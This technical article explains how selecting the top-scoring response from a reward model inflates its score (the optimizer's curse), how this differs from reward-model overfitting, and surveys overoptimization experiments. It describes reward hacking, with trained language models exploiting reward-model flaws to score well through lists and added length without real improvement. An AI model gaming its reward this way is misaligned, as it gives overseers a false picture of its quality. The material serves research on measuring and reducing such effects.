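# The optimizer's curse and reward model overfitting: telling them apart and correcting each

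## Reward models, selection and two kinds of error

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of several responses people would prefer. Developers train it on people's comparisons of pairs of responses, and it can then give any response a numerical score. AI companies use these scores to choose among a language model's outputs and to train the language model itself. The response with the highest score is often worth less than its score, for more than one reason.

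Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord. The system drafts 16 letters, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score, 2.50 on a scale where the average draft gets 0. A large panel of readers then compares that letter with the other drafts and places it at 1.25 on the same scale. The letter is better than most of the other fifteen, but only half as far above average as its score implied. Both figures are averages for a simple case that will serve as the running example. In it, the true values of the 16 candidates have a standard deviation of 1, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is also 1.

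One explanation is that the reward model may have learned chance patterns in its training comparisons that happened to favor this letter. Another is selection, since the highest of 16 imperfect scores is likely to be too high, wherever the scores came from. Gathering more comparisons can make the reward model's errors smaller but will not eliminate them, and the remaining errors will still inflate the highest score.

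### Learning a score from comparisons

Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

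To get from such records to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores 1 point higher, 73 people in 100 would prefer it, and if A scores 2.5 points higher, 92 would. If the landlord letter's score of 2.5 is on this scale, it implies that 92 readers in 100 would prefer the letter to an average draft. At the letter's true value of 1.25, about 78 would.

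Training adjusts the reward model to fit the recorded choices by lowering its average cross-entropy loss over all the comparisons. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes add a lot to the average. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose next-word prediction layer has been replaced with a small layer that outputs a single number. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers go through the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting.

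The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, each reward model's scores therefore include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. We can call a score too high only if scores and true values have a common zero, so here we measure each relative to its average over responses to the prompt.

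The formula also allows for human inconsistency. If one response is better than another by 1, the formula predicts that people will still choose the worse one 27% of the time. Any set of training comparisons will therefore include some choices that other raters, or the same raters on another day, would have made differently.

A response's true value is its worth by the standard that developers want the reward model to predict. Reward-model papers often call this the true or gold reward, and call the model's score the proxy reward. Developers have to choose the standard, because raters differ in expertise, attention and values. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average preference, the preference of a subgroup or something more personal. Everything below assumes that this choice has been made.

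Single-number reward models are still the standard tool, as *Open Rubric System* (2026) says while proposing a complement to them. It objects that one number can hide which criterion drove a judgment. For mathematics and code, developers now often check answers automatically instead of using a reward model. According to Lambert, the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 ends with a stage that combines automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

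### Optimizing the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, the procedure in the landlord example. It draws n candidate responses and returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged but requires the computing time to generate n responses. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call the method widely used but susceptible to reward hacking, which is exploiting weaknesses in a reward model to get high scores without better responses.

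Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters so that responses with high scores become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its original one, averaged over responses from the new distribution. It is zero when the probabilities have not changed.

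For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL divergence from the original policy, while Eisenstein and colleagues use it as an upper bound. With 16 candidates the formula gives 1.84, which means that selection makes a typical winner about six times as probable as it was before. With 60,000 candidates it gives only 10. KL divergence grows much faster in reinforcement learning. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no KL penalty, and reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to reach the same improvement. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization across methods.

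Both methods favor responses whose scores are too high over those whose scores are too low, so users see many overrated responses and few underrated ones. If the penalty has weight $\tau$, ideal reinforcement learning multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is its score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With $\tau = 0.5$, a response whose score is 1 too high gets about 7.4 times the weight it would get with an accurate score, and one whose score is 1 too low gets about 0.14 times. Best-of-n is more extreme because it keeps only the highest-scoring candidate.

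### Splitting the error

The error in a score is the score minus the true value. To see what it consists of, imagine that the developers retrain the reward model many times, each time on a fresh set of comparisons of the same kind and size, and change nothing else about the method. The score of any one response will vary from run to run. Write $s$ for its score in the model actually in use, $\bar{s}$ for its average score over all the retrained models and $v$ for its true value. Then

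$$s - v = (s - \bar{s}) + (\bar{s} - v).$$

The term $s - \bar{s}$ is the model-specific error, which would change with fresh comparisons. The term $\bar{s} - v$ is the systematic error, which recurs in every reward model trained the same way. If a letter scores 2.0, would average 1.4 over many retrainings and is worth 1.0, then 0.6 of its error is model-specific and 0.4 is systematic.

Overfitting means learning chance patterns in the training comparisons that do not recur in new comparisons of the same kind, so the error it causes is model-specific. The random starting values of the training run also contribute to model-specific error.

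Measuring the split between the two kinds of error directly would mean retraining a large reward model hundreds of times. Nobody does this, but Eisenstein and colleagues did something close on a small scale. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. From each they trained five reward models on the same comparisons, again with different seeds. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest of these reward models agreed with about 71% of held-out human choices and differed by less than one percentage point, so they were interchangeable by that test. Yet two reward models from different pretrainings picked different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. The model that picked a summary also scored it higher than the other models did.

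The experiment also shows that whether an error counts as systematic or model-specific depends on which training steps are repeated. Reward models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same winners. These shared errors are systematic for a company that always starts from the same pretrained model, but model-specific for one that also repeats the pretraining.

### Each failure on its own

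When a badly overfitted reward model scores a response drawn at random, the score may be far off, but there is no reason to expect it to be too high. An accidental choice in the training data pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected response's score down with equal force, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. Such accidents therefore cannot raise all the scores at once. Over many random responses the errors cancel, so someone who relied on the scores would often be wrong but would not be disappointed on average.

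The opposite case needs no reward model. Suppose a few people grade each of 16 letters, and an editor publishes the letter with the highest average grade. No model was trained on data, so there is no overfitting, and each average is an unbiased estimate of the letter's worth. The winning grade is still too high on average. For example, suppose there are only two letters, both worth exactly 0, and each grade is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher grade is +1 in three of the four possible combinations and −1 in the other, so the winning grade averages 0.5 for a letter worth 0.

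Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The optimizer's curse is the upward bias in the estimated value of an option that someone chose because its estimate was the highest. Postdecision surprise is the realized value of the chosen option minus its estimated value, so a negative surprise is a disappointment. For the landlord letter, it is 1.25 − 2.50 = −1.25. The bias does not by itself make the choice a bad one. The chosen letter is worth 1.25, while a letter picked at random would have been worth 0 on average.

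Harrison and March analysed postdecision surprise in organizations in 1984, and Smith and Winkler later brought the problem to decision analysis. Reward-model researchers mostly came to it through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Gao and colleagues measured the effect under the name "overoptimization". Some later papers explicitly connect it to the older ideas. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n with an auction in which the highest bidder overpays, the original meaning of "winner's curse". *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) equates its formula for the overstatement with Smith and Winkler's curse.

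### Fitted noise meets selection

In a working system, overfitting makes the optimizer's curse worse. It adds error to the scores, some upward and some downward, and selecting the highest score turns the spread of those errors into an upward bias. If overfitting doubled the standard deviation of the errors in the running example, the average disappointment would rise from 1.25 to about 3.16.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example of the whole sequence, from a noisy comparison to a bad selection. Three responses have true values of 1, 0 and 0. The training data compare the first response with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. By the Bradley–Terry formula, there is a 27% chance that the rater in that single comparison prefers the third response. When this happens, the loss keeps falling however far the third response's score rises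 above the first's, so a model that fits the data fully ranks the third response highest. Selection then returns a response with a true value of 0. In the other 73% of cases, the third response's score falls without limit. This estimate is just as unrealistic, but it does no harm because the first response is still selected.

Unlike the toy example, real reward models give finite scores and generalize across similar responses. But similarly uneven coverage is plausible in preference data, where some kinds of response appear very often and others hardly ever.

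### Errors that survive retraining

Systematic error, such as a reward model always overrating a certain kind of response, is neither overfitting nor the optimizer's curse as Smith and Winkler describe it. It is not overfitting because fresh comparisons would reproduce it. The optimizer's curse arises from selection even when every estimate is unbiased, but here the overrated responses score too high even before selection. Selecting for high scores then makes the problem worse by favoring those responses.

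Eisenstein and colleagues found likely cases when they trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning against their reward models. In the human comparisons, roughly 8% of responses contained lists, with about the same share among preferred and rejected responses. After training, the share rose to around half for three of the five reward models, and also when the five models' scores were pooled. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length under pooled scores, though the summaries people preferred had been only slightly longer than those they rejected. The researchers picked out these patterns by hand, and a few of the lists may well have been improvements. But the raters had shown no preference for lists, and lists became more common with several separately trained reward models, so accidents in any one model are unlikely to explain the increase.

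In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how large the resulting inflation can get outside AI. They simulated assigning refugees to cities, with data built so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method fits a predictive model, picks the assignment with the best predicted employment and uses the model's own prediction to estimate the result. In the simulation, this produced estimated gains of around 60%.

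They note that earlier work on the curse had assumed that estimation errors come only from random noise. They trace the further inflation to two causes. One is the use of models too simple for the process that produced the data, which stay biased however much data there is. The other is regularization, the usual protection against overfitting, which pulls estimates towards zero where data are sparse. In their constructed examples, the inflation persists even when a second model, trained on separate data, does the evaluation. They call all of this the "winner's curse", so the term now covers both errors that retraining would change and errors that it wouldn't.

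## Calculating the inflation that selection alone produces

The theory of the optimizer's curse comes from decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

Smith and Winkler consider a decision maker with n options. Each option has a true value, by which they mean the expected value that an analysis would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. In practice, a company might pay $50,000 for a study when finding the true values would cost millions. The study estimates each option's value, and the company chooses the option with the highest estimate.

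The estimates are wrong but conditionally unbiased. If the consultants could repeat the study many times on the same options, their estimates of each option would average out to its true value. Writing $s_i$ for the estimate of option $i$ and $v_i$ for its true value, as with scores earlier, the assumption is

$$E[s_i \mid v_1, \dots, v_n] = v_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

This holds the true values fixed and lets the estimates vary. The decision maker instead knows the estimates but not the true values, and the two points of view give different averages. In the running example, the scores are unbiased, so letters worth 1.25 score 1.25 on average, but letters that score 2.50 are also worth only 1.25 on average. Good letters are rare, so a letter worth 1.25 with a score 1.25 too high is almost five times as likely as a letter worth 2.50 with an accurate score.

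### The theorem

Smith and Winkler proved that if the estimates are conditionally unbiased, the expected disappointment from choosing the highest one is never negative. The proof takes two inequalities. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out for engineering students. Let $w$ be the winner, the option with the highest estimate, and let $b$ be the option that is really best. Then

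$$s_w - v_w \;\ge\; s_w - v_b \;\ge\; s_b - v_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best one, so replacing $v_w$ with $v_b$ cannot increase the difference. The second holds because no estimate is higher than the winner's. For example, suppose letter A is worth 1 and scores 0.8, while letter B is worth 0 and scores 1.5. B wins, and the three differences are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.2.

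This inequality holds for any set of estimates, biased or not. The last step assumes the estimates are unbiased and averages both sides over repetitions of the study. The best option is the same in every repetition, so the errors in its estimate average to zero, and so does the right-hand side. The average of $s_w - v_w$ must therefore be zero or more. Unbiasedness doesn't make the winner's errors average to zero, because a different option may win each time, and an option tends to win in the repetitions that overestimate it.

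The proof doesn't require normal distributions, independent errors or errors of equal size, and it assumes an unbiased estimate only for the best option. The theorem therefore may not apply when the best option's estimate is too low on average. Smith and Winkler's own remedy has this effect because it shrinks estimates towards a prior mean.

The two inequalities also split the disappointment into parts. One part is $v_b - v_w$, the value lost by not choosing the best option. The other is $s_w - s_b$, the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the best option's. Expected disappointment is the sum of their averages, and it is zero only if the best option always has the highest estimate. (Ben-Haim calls the whole disappointment "regret", a word that many other writers keep for the first part alone.)

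Not every decision disappoints. The winner's estimate is sometimes too low, and the decision maker usually sees only the realized value, which also depends on luck. For example, a sound project can fail because the price of oil falls. Over many decisions, this luck averages out, but the bias from selection remains.

### Options of equal value

The theorem gives only the direction of the bias. Its size is simplest to calculate when all the options have the same true value, because any difference between their estimates is then error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, written $\kappa_n$ here. Smith and Winkler give 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten; for 16 it is 1.77. These figures are in units of the estimates'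 standard deviation, so if consultants' estimates of four equally good projects have a standard deviation of $10 million, the highest estimate will be about $10.3 million too high on average.

If each of the n errors has probability $F(x)$ of falling below $x$, the probability that all of them do is $F(x)^n$. For example, a single normal error has an 84% chance of being less than one standard deviation above zero, but 16 errors have only a 6% chance of all being below that level. Differentiating $F(x)^n$ gives the probability density of the largest error, and integrating $x$ times this density gives the largest error's average.

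The average keeps rising with n, but by less each time. The second option adds 0.56 to it, the third 0.28, the fourth 0.18, the tenth 0.05 and the sixteenth 0.03. A new option changes the maximum only if it beats all the earlier ones, and when all the options are alike, the sixteenth has a one in 16 chance of doing so. Later options that do beat the earlier ones also raise the maximum by less, because normal distributions thin out quickly at high values. The average increase is 1.13 when the second option beats the first, but only 0.48 when the sixteenth beats the previous 15.

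*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, quotes a textbook's figure of about two standard deviations for the expected maximum of 30 options. Even with 60,000 options, the expected maximum is only about 4.3 standard deviations. For a very large number of options n, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, but this approximation is poor for the number of options most people would try. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* points out that it gives 1.67 for four options, when the correct figure is 1.03.

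### Options that differ

Equal true values are the worst case, because the options would tie even if the estimates were perfect. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that the example was a corner case, and another replied that the curse matters less when true values vary more. Smith and Winkler had already examined this with three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, again using independent estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. As $\Delta$ increases, the best option is selected more often and the expected disappointment shrinks.

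They were right about the direction, but the numbers printed in 2006 were too low. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, explained that their simulation model had contained an error, which a reader, Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants, had pointed out. Disappointment falls much more slowly than they first reported:

| Separation between true values | Expected disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Chance of choosing the best option |
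|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1.0, the old table understated the disappointment by more than half. At 2.0, it made the disappointment look almost negligible, when a fifth of a standard deviation remained. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the original page, including the table, twelve years after the correction.

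The old figures match the winning estimate minus the true value of the *best* option, though Smith and Winkler do not describe the error in their simulation. Disappointment is the winning estimate minus the true value of the option *chosen*. At a separation of 1.0, the winning estimate averages 1.22 and the best option is worth 1, which gives the old figure of 0.22. But a worse option has the highest estimate 27% of the time, so the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average, and the disappointment is 0.54. The 0.32 difference is the average value lost by not always choosing the best option, which is the first of the two parts in the proof.

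The same mistake is easy to make with a reward model. Comparing the winning letter's score with the true value of the best letter in the set would hide the cases in which the reward model scored the wrong letter highest.

### A formula for varying true values

Developers do not know the true values of 16 drafts in advance, but they may have some idea of how much drafts usually vary. Suppose that true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_v$, and that the errors are independent of them and of each other, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The scores then have standard deviation $\sigma_s = \sqrt{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}$. Their reliability, the share of their variance that comes from true value, is

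$$r = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

We first calculate the average true value of a letter with a given score. When two quantities are jointly normal, the average of one is a straight-line function of the other, and the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the quantity we know. A score is a true value plus an unrelated error, so the covariance of score and true value is $\sigma_v^2$. Dividing by $\sigma_s^2$ gives the slope, $r$. A letter with score $s$ therefore has an average true value of $rs$.

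This also holds for the winner. Best-of-n selects using only the scores, so once we know a letter's score, learning that it won doesn't change our estimate of its true value. A letter that scored 2.50 with no competitors would also be worth 1.25 on average. Adding candidates only makes it more likely that one of them scores that high.

The last step is the size of the winning score. The scores are n independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, so the highest averages $\sigma_s \kappa_n$. The winner's true value averages $r$ times that, and the difference is the expected disappointment:

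$$E[s_w - v_w] = (1 - r)\,\sigma_s\,\kappa_n.$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives the same result, tests it on language models that rewrite their own instructions, and relates it to the breeder's equation from genetics. If a farmer breeds only from the heaviest animals, the offspring exceed the herd's average weight by only a fraction of the amount their parents did. That fraction is the heritability of weight, and reliability is the corresponding fraction here.

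In the running example, $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$ are both 1, so $\sigma_s$ is 1.41 and $r$ is 0.5. With four candidates, $\kappa_4$ is 1.03, so the winning letter scores 1.46 on average and is worth 0.73. With 16 candidates, $\kappa_{16}$ is 1.77, so the winner scores 2.50 on average and is worth 1.25. Going from four candidates to 16 therefore raises the winner's average score by 1.04 but its average worth by only 0.52.

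These are averages, but an individual winner's score is rarely free of the bias. When true values and errors have equal variances, the chance that the winner of $n$ candidates has a score that is too high is $n/(n+1)$, or four in five with four candidates and 16 in 17 with 16.

Changing the size of the errors has opposite effects on the winner's score and its value. The following figures are for 16 candidates whose true values have a standard deviation of 1:

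| Standard deviation of errors | Reliability | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

The least accurate reward model in the table gives the highest winning scores but selects the worst letters. A developer who compared reward models by the scores of their chosen responses would pick the wrong one, even if all the models used the same scale.

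The formula agrees fairly well with Smith and Winkler's corrected table. For three candidates with $\sigma_v = \sigma_e = 1$, the formula gives 0.60, while the table gives 0.54 for three options worth −1, 0 and 1, which have a sample standard deviation of 1. The two results need not match exactly, because the formula averages over many sets of true values, some bunched together and others widely spread.

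Under these assumptions, the winner's true value and its disappointment stay in the proportion $r$ to $1 - r$ however many candidates there are. Extra candidates increase the overstatement, but they also make the chosen letter better on average. If true value falls as the search grows, there must be another cause, such as errors that are not normal or are related to true value. For example, if a few errors were enormous, the highest scores would come mostly from those errors, and a letter with such a score could be worth less than one with a good score. A very large search depends most on the normal assumption among the highest scores, where it is hardest to check.

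### Errors that candidates share

The formula assumes that each candidate's error is independent of the others', but estimates often share inputs. Smith and Winkler mention a company comparing ways to develop an oil field. Every estimate depends on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground, so if that guess is too high, all the estimates are too high.

They illustrate the effect with a case like the earlier one of two equally good letters with grades of +1 or −1. If the errors are independent, the winning estimate has a 75% chance of being high and is 0.5 too high on average. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are high half the time and low half the time, so the winning estimate has only a 50% chance of being high and is right on average. If the errors are perfectly negatively correlated, one estimate is always high and the other low, so the winner is always 1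 too high.

Only the part of the error that differs between candidates contributes to the optimizer's curse. An error that shifts every candidate's score by the same amount does not change which candidate wins. It makes the winning score wrong for that prompt, but it cancels out over many prompts if it is negative as often as positive. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* therefore treats the shared error as a separate term.

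Suppose half the variance of the errors in the running example is common to all 16 letters. The errors still have a standard deviation of 1, but only the other half of their variance, 0.5, can affect the choice. Among letters for the same prompt, reliability is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and the standard deviation of scores is 1.22. The expected disappointment falls from 1.25 to 0.72, and the winner's expected true value rises from 1.25 to 1.44. If someone estimated reliability by pooling letters from many prompts without subtracting each prompt's average, they would count the shared error as noise and predict the old figure of 1.25.

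Errors that only some of the candidates share are correlated, but they still affect which candidate wins. If a reward model overrates lists for a particular prompt, and five of the 16 letters contain lists, those five have an advantage over the other eleven.

### Disappointment in organizations

Smith and Winkler took the term "postdecision surprise" from Harrison and March, who wrote about organizations. An organization that always chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even when its analysts are unbiased and its choices are sensible.

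In a company, this pattern looks like a fault in the forecasts. Rasmusen (1992) notes that financial officers believe project revenue forecasts are consistently too high. He argues that unbiased errors could produce this impression, because a project that looks unusually profitable probably looks that way partly because of error. The same reasoning could explain why managers turn down projects that look profitable to outsiders. Suppose the average proposal would lose $1 million and forecasts have a reliability of 0.5. If a proposal has a forecast profit of $1 million, its forecast is $2 million above average, but its expected profit is only $1 million above average, which is zero. A manager who rejects it therefore loses nothing on average, though the decision may look too cautious.

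A review of all the forecasts would show that the analysts were unbiased, but companies seldom learn what rejected projects would have earned. In the running example, the errors of all 16 scores average zero. The winner's score is 1.25 too high, so the scores of the 15 rejected letters are about 0.08 too low on average. The scoring method is unbiased, but reviewing only the winners would suggest a large upward bias, and reviewing only the losers a slight downward one.

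### The auction winner's curse

The older term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. According to Thaler (1988), the idea was first discussed in print in 1971 by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. They wanted to know why companies were earning so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. They found that drilling there had returned less than a local credit union, excluding the years before 1950, when land was much cheaper.

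They proposed that a company tends to win the tracts it overvalued and lose the ones it undervalued. Its estimates could then be right on average across all the tracts it bid on but too high for those it won. *On Competitive Bidding* tested this hypothesis with a mathematical model, which supported it and showed that it holds much more generally.

Thaler suggests demonstrating the effect by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The jar is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much it contains. He predicts that the average bid will be well below the value of the coins, because people dislike risk, but that the winning bid will still exceed it.

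The arithmetic is the same as for options of equal value. Suppose a tract is worth $100 million and companies make independent, unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest estimate averages about $121 million with four companies and about $131 million with ten. If every company bid its full estimate, the winner would lose an average of about $21 million with four companies and $31 million with ten.

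An auction, however, has many estimators and one object, while Smith and Winkler's decision maker has many objects and may have only one estimator. Best-of-n is like the second case, since a single reward model scores all 16 letters. The harm also differs. The auction winner loses money because the price depends on the bids, and bidders can avoid the loss by bidding less than they think the tract is worth. If all ten companies bid $31 million below their estimates, the same company would win and would break even on average. In best-of-n, subtracting 1.25 from all 16 scores would make the winning score right on average, but the user would still receive the same letter.

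## Checking whether the selected response is worse or only overrated

A selected response can be worth less than its score and still be better than what a smaller search would usually find. If the system in the running example drafted 60,000 letters instead of 16, the winner would score about 6 on average and be worth about 3. The overstatement would grow from 1.25 to about 3, but the user would also get a much better letter.

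In a downturn, true value falls as the search grows, so the user would have received a better letter from fewer drafts. Smith and Winkler's theorem implies overstatement but not a downturn. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple case of overstatement alone, in which a scorer adds the same constant to every response's true value. Every score is too high, but the ranking is perfect, so a larger search can only help.

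If the selected response is only overrated, the developer can lower the estimate and keep the response. Once a larger search has begun to reduce true value, lowering the estimate doesn't help the user, who needs a smaller search or a better reward model. Besides rising and then falling, true value under an imperfect score can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, according to Wahi's summary of findings by Khalaf and colleagues.

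### Why normal noise does not cause a downturn

Gao and colleagues give a formula for the harmless case. Suppose a score $s$ is a true value $v$ plus an independent error $e$, and both are normally distributed. Responses with score $s$ then have an average true value of

$$E[v \mid s] = E[v] + \big(s - E[v] - E[e]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

The fraction is the reliability $r$, and when both averages are zero, the formula reduces to $rs$, as in the running example. Reliability is positive whenever true values vary, so a higher-scoring response always has a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for errors with any distribution, provided the errors stay within a narrow range and the true values are normally distributed.

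A larger search raises the highest score, so under these assumptions it also raises the selected response's expected value. If that expected value falls as the search grows, the errors must be non-normal or depend on the kind of response.

### A large reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues wanted to measure true value over very long searches, which would have taken too many human ratings. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the standard of true value. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels had none of the random inconsistency of human choices. Drawing the labels at random from the gold model's probabilities had given noisier results. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the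 rest for testing. They then selected responses with the small models and scored the winners with the gold model.

As the search grew, the small models' scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold scores followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, $\beta$ sets how fast the curve bends down, and the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose this formula from searches of up to 1,000 candidates and then ran one of 60,000, which it predicted well. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger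 language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 candidates was "A sponge", which a small reward model scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the small model scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model's scores for riddles aren't very reliable either. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

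They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training comparisons, so the reward model learns to reward length. A large search can then find answers far longer than any in the training data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. In a standard classification of Goodhart's law, this is the "extremal" kind, and selection on ordinary noise is the "regressional" kind. They argue partly by elimination, using the regression formula to rule out normally distributed noise. As they acknowledge, this leaves open errors with other distributions, and the experiment does not separate such errors from the effect of unfamiliar responses.

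Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their small models had 0.6 to 4 billion, and their searches went up to 8,192 candidates. The highest gold score a search could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of training comparisons, though for the smallest model log M fitted almost as well. Returns diminish quickly on either formula. M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and gaining as much again would take 150 million comparisons if the peak score grows with log M, or about 1.2 billion if it grows with the square root of log M. The pattern was similar when random labeling had flipped a third of the choices.

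### True value by score rank

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show where a downturn must come from. Let a response's rank $u$ be the share of the language model's possible responses to the prompt that score lower, so a response with rank 0.99 outscores 99% of them. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of responses at rank $u$. The winner of n candidates has a rank below $u$ only if all n candidates do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating this gives the density of the winner's rank, and the winner's average true value is

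$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

Best-of-n value is therefore a weighted average of true value over the ranks, with more weight on the top ranks as n grows. Half of the winners come from the top 4% of responses with 16 candidates, and nearly half come from the top 1% with 64. Khalaf and colleagues used the same representation earlier.

A small fault at the top of the ranking can therefore make the selected response much worse while barely changing any average over all responses. Suppose true value climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the bottom 99% of ranks, but the top 1% of responses are worthless. A random response is worth 0.495 on average, compared with 0.5 without the fault. The best of 10 is worth 0.82, the highest value for any sample size. The best of 64 is worth 0.52, barely more than a random response, and the best of 256 is worth 0.08.

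An additional candidate changes the selection only if it outscores the current leader, so its expected contribution depends mostly on the slope of $Q$ around rank $n/(n+1)$, which is the 94th percentile for the 17th candidate. If $Q$ never falls, adding candidates never lowers the winner's expected value. Gui and colleagues also prove that the best-of-n curve cannot have more turns than $Q$. When $Q$ has a single peak, a developer can therefore stop at the first n where another candidate brings no gain, because later candidates won't either.

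### How very large errors decide the outcome

Whether $Q$ falls at the top depends on whether the highest scores come from high true values or large errors. Suppose half the answers are right, with a true value of 1, and half are wrong, with a true value of 0. The errors in their scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 5 is then either right with an error of 4 or wrong with an error of 5. If the errors are normal, an error of 4 is 90 times as likely as an error of 5, so the answer is almost certainly right.

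Each extra unit of size makes a Laplace error less likely by the same factor, so the right answer is about four times as likely as the wrong one, and a higher score does not improve those odds. Enormous errors are much more common under heavy-tailed distributions, and an error of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99. A score of 100 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the answer is right. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is right. Its third row uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. In the last row, the errors are normal but have a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong answers.

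| Errors | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t) | 86% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Normal, larger for wrong answers | 69% | 60% | 12% | under 0.1% |

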